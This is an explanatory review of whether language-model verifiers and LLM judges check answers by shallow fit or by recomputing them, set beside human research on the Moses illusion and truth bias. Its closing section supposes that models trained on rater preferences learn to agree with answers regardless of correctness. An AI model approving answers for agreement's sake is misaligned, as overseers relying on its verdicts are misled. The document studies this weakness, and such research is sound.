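# Do language models verify claims by shallow compatibility instead of recomputation?

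## Two ways to check an answer

Language models grade answers as well as write them. Suppose a model has to judge whether the solution "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples" is correct. The model could add 5 and 8, get 13 and reject the solution. It could also compare the total in the sum with the total in the conclusion, find 16 in both places and accept. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small language models solutions with this kind of error, and all four had great difficulty rejecting them.

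A candidate is the answer or solution being checked. A compatibility check accepts a candidate because it fits the question, the surrounding text or what is familiar, without deriving the answer. Recomputation derives the answer again and compares the result with the candidate. The two checks often give the same verdict, but they differ on wrong answers that fit. Correct solutions tend to fit their questions, so a compatibility check accepts them. It also catches some errors. If the solution had read "5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples", the mismatch between 13 and 16 would have exposed the error without any addition.

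A check can also be quick without being shallow. A certificate check is a sound test that doesn't require solving the problem again. For example, to test whether 3 solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0, we can substitute 3 for x and see that 9 − 15 + 6 is zero. In a much larger example, *RSA-896* (Weis, September 2026) gives two 135-digit factors of a 270-digit number, found with the help of Claude. The factors were hard to find, but anyone with a computer can confirm them with one multiplication.

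A certificate check is trustworthy because a wrong candidate cannot pass it, and many quick tests lack that property. For example, an odd number plus an even number is always odd, so 5 + 8 cannot be 16. But 15 would pass the same test, so passing it does not prove that a sum is correct. Even a sound test covers only the claim it tests. Substitution shows that 3 is a solution of the equation above, but not whether there are other solutions (2 is one). *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a checker that uses little compute to test individual claims while a model is still reasoning, and notes that such local tests cannot establish whether the solution addresses the intended problem or starts from valid premises.

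### How a model arrives at a verdict

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. It turns each token into a list of numbers and processes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's output and combines information from the tokens so far. The model uses the final layer's output to predict the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. If the model has to reply with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect", it must do all its checking within that pass. If it can write out its reasoning first, called a chain of thought, each token it writes becomes input for later passes.

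Within a single pass, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result computed in a late layer can reach an early layer only through a written token. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measured how much step-by-step work can take place between one readable token and the next by counting the longest chain of simple operations in which each needs the result of the one before. For Google's Gemma 3 models, this chain has at most about 4,500 operations in the smallest version and 11,700 in the largest. The limit grows with the number of layers but only logarithmically with the length of the text. A verifier that answers in one word therefore has hardly more sequential steps for a ten-page proof than for a ten-line one.

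*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also supports this with a theoretical result about the transformer, the design most language models use. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision that answers at once can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. With T steps of chain of thought, it can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can solve. In the paper's experiments, writing out steps greatly improved performance on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each step depends on the previous one.

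Recomputing a long derivation may not fit into a single pass, and a written check makes room for it. But a chain of thought can also go through the candidate answer's own steps and approve each one without deriving anything. Lack of room doesn't explain the failure in the apples example either. Adding two single digits fits easily into one pass, and the four models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied all predicted the right sum every time when they had to complete the equation. When the models judged an answer, they relied instead on "consistency heads", components that compare the digits in one place with the digits in another.

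### Generators, verifiers and judges

The generator is the model that produces a candidate answer, and the verifier is the model or system component that accepts or rejects it. In self-verification, one model does both. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "generative verifier" for a verifier that writes a chain of thought before its verdict.

A large language model (LLM) that grades answers in place of a person is usually called an LLM judge. Some judges are given the correct answer. In the standard set-up, which *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes, the judge receives the question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must decide whether the candidate is right according to the reference. A reference-free judge, the kind Zhou (2026) examined in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, receives only the question and the candidate. Because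 it has no answer key, it must either check the candidate for compatibility or recompute the answer.

In practice, the judge nearly always sees the candidate answer from the start. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) surveys the default judge templates and documented examples of eight software frameworks, including DeepEval, LangChain and MLflow. Every configuration makes a single call to the model, with the question, the candidate answer and any reference answer in the same prompt. Nine of the configurations tell the judge to work through the problem step by step, but the candidate answer is already in the prompt when it starts.

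### Two acceptance rates

A verifier can reject right answers or accept wrong ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate these errors. The correct acceptance rate is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts (papers often call this the true positive rate). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false positive rate, or one minus the true negative rate). A verifier that accepts every answer has a rate of 100% on both.

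Take 100 candidates of which 60 are right, and a verifier with a correct acceptance rate of 95%. It accepts 57 of the right ones. If its false acceptance rate is 70%, it also accepts 28 of the 40 wrong ones, so that 57 of 85 accepted answers are right, or 67%. Without any verifier the figure would have been 60%. Bring the false acceptance rate down to 10% and only 4 wrong answers get through; now 57 of 61 are right, or 93%. In general, if p is the share of candidates that are right, c the correct acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate, the share of accepted answers that are right is

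pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

The formula also shows that false acceptance matters most when the generator is weak. Suppose only 20 of the 100 candidates are right. With the verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers, only 25% of the accepted answers are right. With the verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers, 70% are.

Both rates depend on more than the verifier. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models grade one another's answers and found that right answers were easier to recognise on easy problems, while wrong answers were harder to catch when a strong model had written them. A verifier's false acceptance rate on obvious mistakes is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on convincing ones.

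### Is checking easier than solving?

Many methods for improving and supervising AI systems assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. The usual argument, made recently in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), is that a solver has to search a vast space of possibilities, while a checker has to look at only one candidate. Computer science has a precise version of this idea in the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Whether a computer can also solve all of those problems quickly is the unsolved P versus NP question, and most researchers expect the answer to be no.

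Factoring and substitution support the belief, and so does sudoku, which Wei lists in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Filling in the grid takes many attempts, while checking a full one only requires looking along its rows, columns and boxes. But Wei also lists cases where checking is no easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Jane's apples are like the 900-digit sum, because unless you can look up the answer, you can do little to check it except do the arithmetic.

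Checking may also be no easier than answering when the question is about an image. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, compare checking an equation with checking a claim about a medical scan. A verifier can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it, without solving the equation. But a proposed answer such as "the lesion is on the left" supplies a hypothesis without evidence, so the verifier still has to find the lesion in the image, just as the generator did.

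A model may also be unable to do a check that is easy in principle. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models grade their own answers, kept the ones that passed and measured how much accuracy rose. On four-by-four sudokus, only the largest of the four Qwen-2 models they tested improved, from about 9% right to about 26%. Training can teach a model to check answers. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, a 2025 paper, models learned to verify Hamiltonian cycles (round trips that visit every point of a network once) without becoming able to produce them.

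The evidence on plain facts conflicts. Song and colleagues expected models to be no better at checking facts than at stating them, since a model either has learned a fact or has not. On a set of factual questions, self-grading changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) did find an advantage for checking in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models could verify a fact before they could state it. On basketball results from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, yet accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Much of the difference between the studies may be due to the source of the wrong answers. Song and colleagues used the model's own mistakes, which were already probable enough for the model to generate,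 while Davidson and colleagues supplied false answers from outside.

In a further experiment, Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a changed version of each fact. Afterwards the models stated the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to verify the answers, they accepted both. A model that recalled its own answer and compared it with the candidate would have rejected the old one. Checking facts may therefore be easier partly because it relies on recognition, which is a compatibility check.

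### Telling the checks apart

Both procedures often reach the same verdict, so an experiment needs cases where they would differ, such as consistent errors. If a verifier rejects "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples" but accepts "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples", it is comparing the numbers and not adding them.

A more general method is to have the verifier solve the problem without seeing the candidate answer, then compare the two answers. If the verifier accepted a wrong candidate it was shown but now gets the right answer, seeing the candidate led to the error. The test is less informative when the verifier arrives at the same wrong answer, because it may have recomputed the answer both times and repeated a mistake. In a variant called commit-first judging, the judge states its own answer before it uses the candidate.

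Zhou turns the comparison with solving into a numerical limit. Imagine a verifier that derives its answer independently of the candidate and accepts only an exact match. It can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake itself, so

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − solve accuracy,

where solve accuracy is how often the verifier gets the right answer when it solves the problem itself. A verifier that solves 90% of the problems should accept at most 10% of the wrong candidates. If it accepts 70%, it is not doing what the recomputation account describes. The solve accuracy has to come from the very problems on which the candidates are wrong, as these are often harder than the rest and an average over the whole test would set the limit too low. And staying under the limit proves little, since a verifier that rejects everything does so too.

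All of these tests infer the procedure from the verdicts. Interventions inside the network can test which components affect the verdict. In activation patching, researchers run the model on a solution that it rejects and record the internal values of one component. They then run it on a solution that it accepts, substitute the recorded values, and see whether the verdict moves towards rejection. If it does, the component affects the verdict, and its behaviour on other inputs can show whether it compares numbers already in the solution or carries a freshly computed result. The method needs access to the model's internals, so most such work uses small open models. Findings about two-digit sums in those models may not hold for large models that reason at length.

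## How people check claims by fit and ease

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have asked whether people check an answer by working it out again. Their standard experiment is the arithmetic verification task, in which participants see an equation such as 5 + 2 = 7 and say as quickly as they can whether it is true. In a production task, participants see only "5 + 2 =" and supply the answer. If people verify a sum by producing it, then whatever makes a sum hard to produce should make it equally hard to verify.

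### Judging sums true or false

The oldest theory of how people check a sum is that they recompute it and say "true" if their result matches the answer on the screen. Zbrodoff and Logan (2000), in *When it hurts to be misled*, argue that people more often rely on recognition, which would be a compatibility check. In their account, the whole equation, including the proposed answer, acts as a cue to memory, and people say "true" if the memory response is strong enough.

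Some of the evidence comes from how long people take to reject different wrong answers. Campbell and Tarling (1996), in *Retrieval processes in arithmetic production and verification*, cite a finding that people reject a sum that is off by 13 faster than they accept a true one. This suggests that people can tell such an answer is implausible without retrieving the right one. In a 1986 experiment, Zbrodoff and Logan found that people took longer to reject 3 + 4 = 12 than 3 + 4 = 11. The answer 12 fits the numbers because it is their product, though not their sum. Someone who had already worked out 7 would have no reason to find 12 harder to reject than 11.

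Krueger and Hallford (1984) found that people also reject a wrong sum faster if it breaks the parity rule, meaning that it is odd when it should be even or even when it should be odd. For example, people reject 2 + 2 = 5 faster than 2 + 2 = 6. Krueger (1986) studied the same effect in multiplication. *The Odd-Even Effect in Addition*, a later study, found a strong effect when both numbers were even, and discusses whether people use the parity rule or are simply familiar with even results. Only the rule is a sound reason to reject an answer, but either way, people can reject it without knowing the sum.

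A 1990 experiment by Zbrodoff and Logan tested the recomputation theory more directly. They showed participants "3 + 4 =" and, after a delay, the complete equation to be judged. The size of the digits affects how long people take to produce a sum. If participants produced the sum during the delay, they would only need to compare two numbers when the equation appeared, so the size of the digits should no longer affect their response time. It still did, even when participants could make the delay as long as they liked. Zbrodoff and Logan concluded that people had waited for the whole equation and then judged how well it matched their memory.

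Two further findings suggest that producing and verifying answers are different processes. When Campbell and Tarling had people alternate between the two tasks, wrong answers in production tended to repeat the correct answers to earlier problems, more often ones the person had solved than ones the person had verified. In 1992, Dagenbach and McCloskey described a patient with brain damage who was worse at producing answers than at verifying them, which should be impossible if verifying includes producing.

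Zbrodoff and Logan (2000) propose that people avoid recomputing even easy sums because the answer they are shown interferes with the calculation. They showed people equations such as 3 + 4 = 9 and told them to ignore the answer and give the correct sum. They ran four experiments with 32 participants each, and every false answer was off by two, so people couldn't use parity to tell that it was false. In the first experiment, people took 56 milliseconds longer when the answer shown was false than when it was true. In the second, they took 55 milliseconds longer with a false answer than with a blank, which suggests that false answers slowed people down and true ones didn't help them. The delay was smaller when false answers were compared with letters (25 milliseconds) or symbols (22 milliseconds) in place of an answer.

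These delays are small. Responses took about a second, and false answers reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. Zbrodoff and Logan acknowledge that the interference makes recomputing a less attractive strategy but doesn't directly refute the recomputation theory. People can recompute if they choose to, as anyone can confirm by checking 9 + 7 = 15. Campbell and Tarling consider it plausible that people retrieve the answer and compare it with the one given, but expect this to depend on the conditions.

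The experiments also use single-digit sums, which most adults know by heart. Hardly anyone has memorized a sum like 4,817 + 2,946 = 7,763, so people have to add the numbers to confirm it.

### The Moses illusion

People usually check statements about the world against memory, as they do single-digit sums. In the early 1980s the psychologist Lynne Reder argued that people often judge whether a statement is plausible instead of searching memory for the specific fact, even when asked to recognise a statement they have seen before. The best-known evidence for such checks is the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson described in 1981. They asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, and most answered "two" even though they knew that the Ark was Noah's.

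Büttner's doctoral thesis, *Moses and the Ark* (2002), tabulates the results of two decades of such experiments. In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, which used only four such questions, people missed the error 52.3% of the time. In their second, people only had to judge whether statements were true or false, and they still missed the error 26.5% of the time. The two experiments also presented the material differently, so the change of task may not explain the whole difference.

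*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) reviews the results of Reder and Kusbit's 1991 tests of several explanations. People were faster and more accurate when told to ignore errors and answer the gist of the question than when told to spot errors. This counts against the explanation that people notice the error but politely answer the question they think the speaker meant, because spotting errors should then be easier than overlooking them.

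People might also fail to read the wrong word properly. To test this, Reder and Kusbit showed the questions one word at a time and measured how long people spent on each word. If anything, people spent longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it. A third possibility is that the relevant fact doesn't come to mind. Reder and Kusbit had participants study the correct facts just before the test. This made their answers faster and more accurate but did not reliably help them notice errors. In Büttner's table, the illusion rates are 31% with study and 35% without in one pair of experiments, and 24% and 29% in another.

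Reder and Kusbit concluded that people only partially compare the question with memory. As people read, they match its terms to what they have stored and accept each term if it overlaps enough with the rest. The overlap required depends on the situation. People accept Moses in place of Noah because both are Old Testament figures who received commands from God, and water features in both their stories. Richard Nixon has too little overlap, so people notice at once if the question has him taking the animals on board.

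Kamas and colleagues point out that memory could hardly work without some tolerance for imperfect matches. People rarely ask about a fact in the same words that someone else learned it in, and a friend looks a little different at every meeting. If memory accepted only perfect matches, people would fail to recognise most of what they know.

### How fit decides which errors people miss

If people accept any word that overlaps enough with the right one, they should miss more errors when the wrong word is closer to it. In a 1990 experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul, listed in Büttner's table, people judged sentences true or false. They missed 29% of errors when the wrong name was closely related to the right one and 16% when it was more distantly related.

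People also miss a wrong name more often when it sounds like the right one. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* (2000) used questions such as what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accepted these questions, although they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. The study also tested "mega-Moses" questions, in which the wrong name resembled the right one in both meaning and sound. According to Büttner, people responded correctly to 91% of the questions with an unrelated name, 70% of those with a name related in meaning and 51% of the mega-Moses questions.

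People can also miss a wrong word because it fits the scene, even when it makes the question nonsensical. In 1993 Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of an accident should be buried. When the accident was a plane crash, between 26% and 46% noticed that survivors shouldn't be buried, depending on the wording. When it was a bicycle crash, between 73% and 93% did. Both versions contain the same error, but burial is a much more natural topic after a plane crash, and this seems to have been enough for many people to accept the question.

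These results also make it unlikely that people miss the errors because they don't know the facts. Most of the experiments in Büttner's table checked participants' knowledge. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) cites an earlier experiment with multiple-choice questions in which people fell for the illusion on 54% of trials, and on 52% when the researchers left out questions whose facts a participant didn't know.

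### What warnings, emphasis and time achieve

Telling people to expect errors does not remove the illusion. Kamas and colleagues told students that some questions would have no literal answer, gave them an example and asked them to answer such questions with "can't say". They also displayed the correct response after every question. The students still missed 24% to 33% of the errors.

The share of errors students missed depended on which word the researchers had emphasised. Before the test, the students had studied the correct facts, some with the critical word in capitals ("NOAH took two animals") and some with the answer in capitals ("Noah took TWO animals"). They missed the fewest errors (24%) when NOAH was emphasised and the most (33%) when TWO was. Emphasising the right word therefore appears to improve checking, although students who had studied the NOAH version also answered fewer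 ordinary questions correctly (90% compared with 94%), partly because they said "can't say" more often when nothing was wrong.

Kamas and colleagues used signal detection analysis to separate how well students could tell two kinds of item apart (sensitivity) from how ready they were to give one of the two responses (bias). On a scale where 1 is perfect, sensitivity was 0.896 with NOAH in capitals and 0.865 with TWO in capitals, and the difference was not significant. The emphasis had mainly made students more willing to object. In the terms used for verifiers, their false acceptance rate and correct acceptance rate had both fallen.

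Some measures do seem to improve the check itself. In a later experiment in the same paper, according to Büttner, capitalising the critical word in the test question raised sensitivity as well as changing the bias. In another, people missed 30% of the errors after answering a question that drew attention to a difference between the right and wrong names, compared with 42% after an irrelevant question. Drawing attention to a similarity made no difference (41%). This supports the view of Kamas and colleagues that people match individual features of a concept rather than whole words. If so, a useful warning would have to direct attention to a feature that distinguishes the two names.

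General instructions to be accurate also help somewhat. In a 1997 study by van Jaarsveld and colleagues, people judged whether questions were accurately phrased. They missed 32.9% of the errors when told to weigh speed and accuracy equally, and 18.3% when told to emphasize accuracy.

Beucler and colleagues tested how much extra time helps people notice errors in questions. They gave 100 people 20 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained an error, and told them that some questions were impossible to answer. Participants first had five seconds to answer each question while remembering a pattern of crosses. They then saw the question again and could take as long as they liked. On the questions with an error, accuracy was 20.4% for the first response and 35.9% for the second. On ordinary questions it was 89.1% and 92%, so most participants evidently knew the facts.

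More than half of the correct final responses to the flawed questions had already been correct under time pressure, so the people who gave them had noticed the error without needing to deliberate. On 62.9% of the flawed questions, people were wrong both under time pressure and in their final response. Thinking longer may not help much if people reconsider the answer ("two") without rechecking the premise (Moses).

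Beucler and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their answers. Those who missed an error were less confident than they were on ordinary questions, even under time pressure. People therefore seem to sense a poor fit more often than they act on it.

### Ease of reading and repetition

A claim can also seem right because it is easy to process. Processing fluency is the ease with which a person reads, understands or recalls something. Familiar material is usually easier to process, so people take what is easy to process to be familiar. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, review evidence that fluency also influences judgements of truth. In an experiment by Reber and Schwarz (1999), people were more likely to judge a statement such as "Orsono is a city in Chile" true when its colour stood out clearly from the background. Other researchers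 found that people were more inclined to believe a rhyming saying ("woes unite foes") than a non-rhyming one with the same meaning.

People are also more likely to judge a statement true if they have encountered it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, which Hasher and colleagues reported in 1977. Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition can make a statement seem truer even when it contradicts something people know. As in the Moses illusion, people have the knowledge that would expose the error but don't use it.

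Song and Schwarz suggest that when a statement seems familiar, people assume they have heard it before and that others probably believe it, and they take this as a reason to think it is true. They may also examine familiar material less closely.

This led Song and Schwarz to predict that people would catch more errors in text that is hard to read. They gave 32 students the Moses question in either a clear black typeface or a grey script. In the clear typeface, 15 of 17 students answered "two" (88%), compared with 8 of 15 in the script (53%). In a second experiment, 60 students read a question about Joshua being swallowed, though in the Bible it was Jonah. In the clear typeface, 47% answered "whale" or "fish", compared with 23% in the script.

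But the students also did worse on an ordinary question in the script. When Song and Schwarz asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, 88% answered "Switzerland" in the clear typeface and 53% in the script. This 35-point drop was the same size as the drop in wrong answers to the Moses question. In the second experiment the share fell from 63% to 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. Song and Schwarz conclude that hard-to-read text makes people less willing to rely on the first answer that comes to mind, which helps if that answer is wrong and hurts if it is right. As with the capitals in Kamas and colleagues' experiment, people became more cautious, but there is little sign that they got better at telling good questions from bad ones.

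Even the increase in caution is uncertain. The two experiments were small, and each student answered only one flawed question. Song and Schwarz also cite an experiment in which difficult reading improved people's performance on reasoning tasks, but Meyer and colleagues reported in 2015 that attempts to repeat that kind of result with hard-to-read type had not found the expected benefit. The failed replications concern the idea that difficulty makes people think harder, not the separate finding that people are more likely to believe what is familiar or easy to process.

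### When fit and ease are good guides

Relying on familiarity may be reasonable because most statements people encounter are true. Truth-default theory, an account of why people believe one another, starts from a similar observation. True statements may also become familiar more easily than false ones, because a question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. People who know the answer all repeat it, while those who guess make different mistakes.

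Suppose someone judges statements by how familiar they feel, and so accepts 90% of true statements and 60% of false ones. If 90% of the statements this person meets are true, then 93% of those accepted will be true. Accepting every statement would give 90%, so the check adds little. If only half of the statements are true, as in many of these experiments, the share of accepted statements that are true falls to 60%. When most statements are true, a person could therefore rely on a weak check for years, seldom be wrong, and rarely find out how weak it is.

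Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, varied how many of the questions contained an error. People were better at catching errors when errors were more common, but they still missed many. High illusion rates in an experiment may therefore partly reflect habits that people formed where errors are rare.

Familiarity is a poor guide to truth when false claims circulate as widely as true ones, or when many people share a misconception. Ease of reading is even less reliable, because a clear typeface makes a false statement as easy to read as a true one.

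## Why people tend to accept claims, and what this predicts for models

People who miss the error in the Moses question accept a claim they know enough to reject. Psychologists have long disagreed about why people accept claims so easily. One theory is that people can't understand a claim without initially believing it.

The idea goes back to Baruch Spinoza, who thought that understanding a claim already means accepting it, and that people reject false claims in a second step. René Descartes had held that people first understand a claim, without taking it as true or false, and then decide whether to believe it. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) compare Spinoza's version of the mind to a library that tags only its fiction. This saves work if most of the books are nonfiction, but a novel the librarian hasn't read yet looks just like nonfiction.

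The two accounts predict the same verdicts unless something interrupts the process. If Spinoza was right, an interruption should make people mistake false claims for true ones but not the reverse, because only rejection needs the second step.

### Interrupting people as they judge

To test this, Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students that they would learn some words of the Hopi language. A screen showed made-up definitions such as "A twyrin is a doctor", usually followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded just after this word, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. In a later test, the students correctly identified 55% of the true definitions when no tone had interrupted them and 58% when one had. For false definitions, the interruption reduced this from 55% to 35%.

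A second experiment tested whether expecting a falsehood keeps people from accepting it. Eighteen women watched videos of smiling men and learned, either before or after each face, whether the man's happiness was real. Interruptions reduced correct identification of false smiles from 65% to 35% and had no significant effect on identification of real ones. Knowing in advance that a smile was false made no difference.

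In a third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and then judged statements about it. They correctly judged 83.1% of false statements they were seeing for the first time, but only 75.5% of those they had speed-read a few seconds earlier. Students who had judged a statement the first time, instead of just reading it, became more accurate the second time.

*You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) tested more consequential judgements. Participants acted as judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other less serious. Half of the participants also watched for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. According to Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, these distracted readers recommended a prison term almost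 twice as long when the false statements made the crime seem worse as when they made it seem less serious. Undistracted readers recommended averages of 7.03 and 6.03 years. In another experiment, time pressure led people to use false information when they judged how much they liked a student.

### Objections to the two-step account

Participants in the Hopi experiment could not know anything about twyrins, so their only reason to reject a definition was the word "false" on the screen. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, therefore repeated the experiment with real statements. When students knew little about the subject ("toothpaste contains sulfur"), distraction reduced their accuracy on false statements from 55% to 45%. When they had firm knowledge ("soft soap is edible"), accuracy was 83% without distraction and 79% with it, which was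 not a significant difference.

Richter and colleagues also found that people check statements without being asked to. In one experiment, 32 students read short sentences one word at a time and only had to say whether a word was spelled correctly. They took 893 milliseconds to confirm the spelling of the last word when the sentence was false, compared with 744 milliseconds when it was true. The words in the false sentences were as closely associated as those in the true ones, so an odd combination of words is unlikely to explain the delay. *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) cites a similar result from Hasson and colleagues (2005), who found that reading a false statement makes it harder to give a positive response in an unrelated task.

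This routine check is still a compatibility check, because people only compare the sentence with what they already know. Almost everyone confidently rejects "soft soap is edible" this way. But the same check can miss the error when a sentence puts Moses on the Ark instead of Noah, because Moses fits that story much better than soap fits with food.

Another objection to Spinoza's account is that the results depend on how much people learn when they hear that a statement is false. Hearing that a twyrin is not a doctor doesn't tell them what it is. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* contrasts this with statements such as "Amy is liberal". People who learn that this is false remember that Amy is conservative, and the results no longer fit Spinoza's account.

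Guessing may also explain part of the effect, since someone who remembers a definition but not its label might guess "true". Gilbert and colleagues considered this and noted that when students mistook a new definition for one they had seen, they called it false more often than true. But people may guess differently about a sentence they correctly recognise. Nadarevic and Erdfelder separated memory from guessing in their analyses and found more support for Descartes' account than for Spinoza's.

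Pantazi and colleagues question whether distraction matters. They had 74 students listen to crime reports in which one speaker read the true statements and another read the false ones. The students knew which speaker to disregard, but they still judged the offender more harshly when the false statements made the crime seem worse. Those who had to count verbs while listening were no more affected than the others. A version with text on a screen, much closer to the 1993 experiment, gave the same result with 43 students.

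When the students misjudged statements that had not appeared in the reports, they more often took them for false than for true, so they were not simply calling everything true. Pantazi and colleagues suggest that the bias arises after comprehension, when people remember a statement but forget its label. If so, a person could reject a claim while reading it and still believe it later.

Spinoza's view that understanding a claim requires believing it still has philosophical defenders, including *Belief*, but the evidence for it is now weak. There is much stronger evidence for a truth bias, a tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants.

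### When it pays to believe people

Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine published in 2014, attributes the bias to how people interact. Most communication is honest, so presuming honesty makes it efficient, though people are occasionally deceived. Unlike the automatic belief in Gilbert's account, this presumption can be abandoned when people have reason to be suspicious.

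Street offers a rival account, the "adaptive lie detector", in which people have no fixed default but make a sensible decision under uncertainty. *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes* (Street and Kingstone, 2016) also explains the truth bias without automatic belief. On either view, people who can't tell whether a claim is true may still do well to rely on what is usually true.

People often can't tell lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents with 24,483 judges, who had no training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, which in the terms used for verifiers is a correct acceptance rate of 61% and a false acceptance rate of 53%.

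Studies of this kind usually present as many lies as truths, a practice that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) calls ubiquitous. Outside the laboratory, lies are probably much rarer. If p is the share of statements that are true, someone with the average judge's two rates is right in a share of cases equal to

0.61p + 0.47(1 − p),

while someone who believes everything is right in a share p. If 90% of statements are true, the judge is right about 60% of the time and the believer 90%. The believer does better whenever more than about 55% of statements are true. This assumes that the judge's rates stay the same and that both kinds of error are equally costly, although believing one lie can cost more than doubting many truths.

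Believing everything also stops being a good strategy when someone selects the claims. A swindler might try out ten stories and keep the two that people believe. Listeners will accept those two far more often than the average lie, so the 53% figure no longer applies. If listeners judge by plausibility, the swindler has also discarded the implausible stories they would have caught.

### Seven predictions for language models

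The human findings suggest how a language model would verify claims if it relied on compatibility checks. These predictions don't depend on Gilbert's account being right, because they are based on how people behave.

1. Errors that are consistent with their surroundings will pass more often than errors that clash with them. In Pantazi and colleagues' experiments, students more often mistook false statements for true ones than the reverse when the statements formed a coherent story. When a separate experiment presented them one by one in a list, this difference disappeared overall. A verifier should likewise miss more errors when the later steps of a solution agree with the mistake.

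2. Near-miss answers will pass more often than absurd ones. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but the pattern reversed when they were implausible. A verifier that judges by plausibility should therefore also reject more right answers when they are surprising.

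3. Familiar or fluent wording will raise acceptance. Reber and Schwarz found this for people when they made statements easier to read. How a speaker comes across matters too: *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, a 2011 set of meta-analyses, found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). If models behave similarly, polishing the wording of a solution should raise its chances whether or not the answer is right.

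4. Wrong acceptances will outnumber wrong rejections when there are as many wrong candidates as right ones. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's analysis accepted 53% of lies but rejected only 39% of truths.

5. A model's own answers will pass more easily than other answers. The human evidence for this is indirect. Gilbert and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Swann and Giuliano, in which merely entertaining a belief made evidence that might confirm it seem more informative. In Beucler and colleagues' experiment, people who had missed the error in a question usually missed it again when they could reconsider their answer. But neither study compared people's judgements of their own answers with their judgements of someone else's. To test models fairly, researchers would need to compare answers that are equally hard to judge.

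6. Telling a model to check carefully will help less than making it produce an answer. Richter and colleagues asked some students to keep track of whether statements were true and others only to memorise them. The first group was no better at rejecting false statements later, although the experiment was small and used only statements about familiar subjects. By contrast, the people in Zbrodoff and Logan's experiments who had to give the correct sum nearly always did so, even with a wrong answer on the screen. Instructions may still have some effect, since people missed fewer errors in van Jaarsveld and colleagues' study when told to emphasise accuracy.

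7. Knowing the right answer will not guarantee that a model uses it. The Moses illusion shows this in people, and Pantazi and colleagues describe a similar result from the 1990s. Fiedler and colleagues asked people whether a certain person was aggressive. People who said no still tended to rate the person as aggressive later. A model should therefore sometimes accept a wrong answer to a problem that it solves correctly on its own. Richter and colleagues' results suggest that this should happen less when the model's knowledge is firm and the answer plainly contradicts it.

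A verifier that recomputes could also show some of these patterns. For example, it might accept near misses if its calculations were slightly inaccurate. Having it solve the same problem without seeing the candidate answer would help distinguish recomputation from a shallow compatibility check.

### Limits of the analogy

People seem to take the feeling that a claim is easy to process as a sign that it is true. A model has no such feeling. It assigns a probability to each token, and familiar wording usually gets a higher probability, but this measures how predictable the text is. Even if models accept predictable answers more often, the cause may not be the same as in people.

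Interrupting a person also has no close equivalent in a model. A tone can distract someone from a claim, but a model runs every token through the same layers. Researchers can limit how much reasoning a model writes out, but that restricts what it can work out and doesn't test whether it initially accepted the claim.

The research on lies also concerns trust between people. Levine's theory is about whether a speaker is honest, but someone who gets a sum wrong usually isn't lying. People may hesitate to accuse a speaker of lying for social reasons that don't apply to marking a sum.

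Training could produce the same behaviour in other ways. If most of the worked solutions in a model's training data are correct, the model may learn that solutions usually are. If people rate its replies and prefer agreement, it may learn to agree. It may also favour the word "yes". Researchers can test for this by asking both "Is this answer right?" and "Is this answer wrong?" about the same answer. A model that says yes to both is biased towards that word, and its "yes" is little evidence of how it checks claims.

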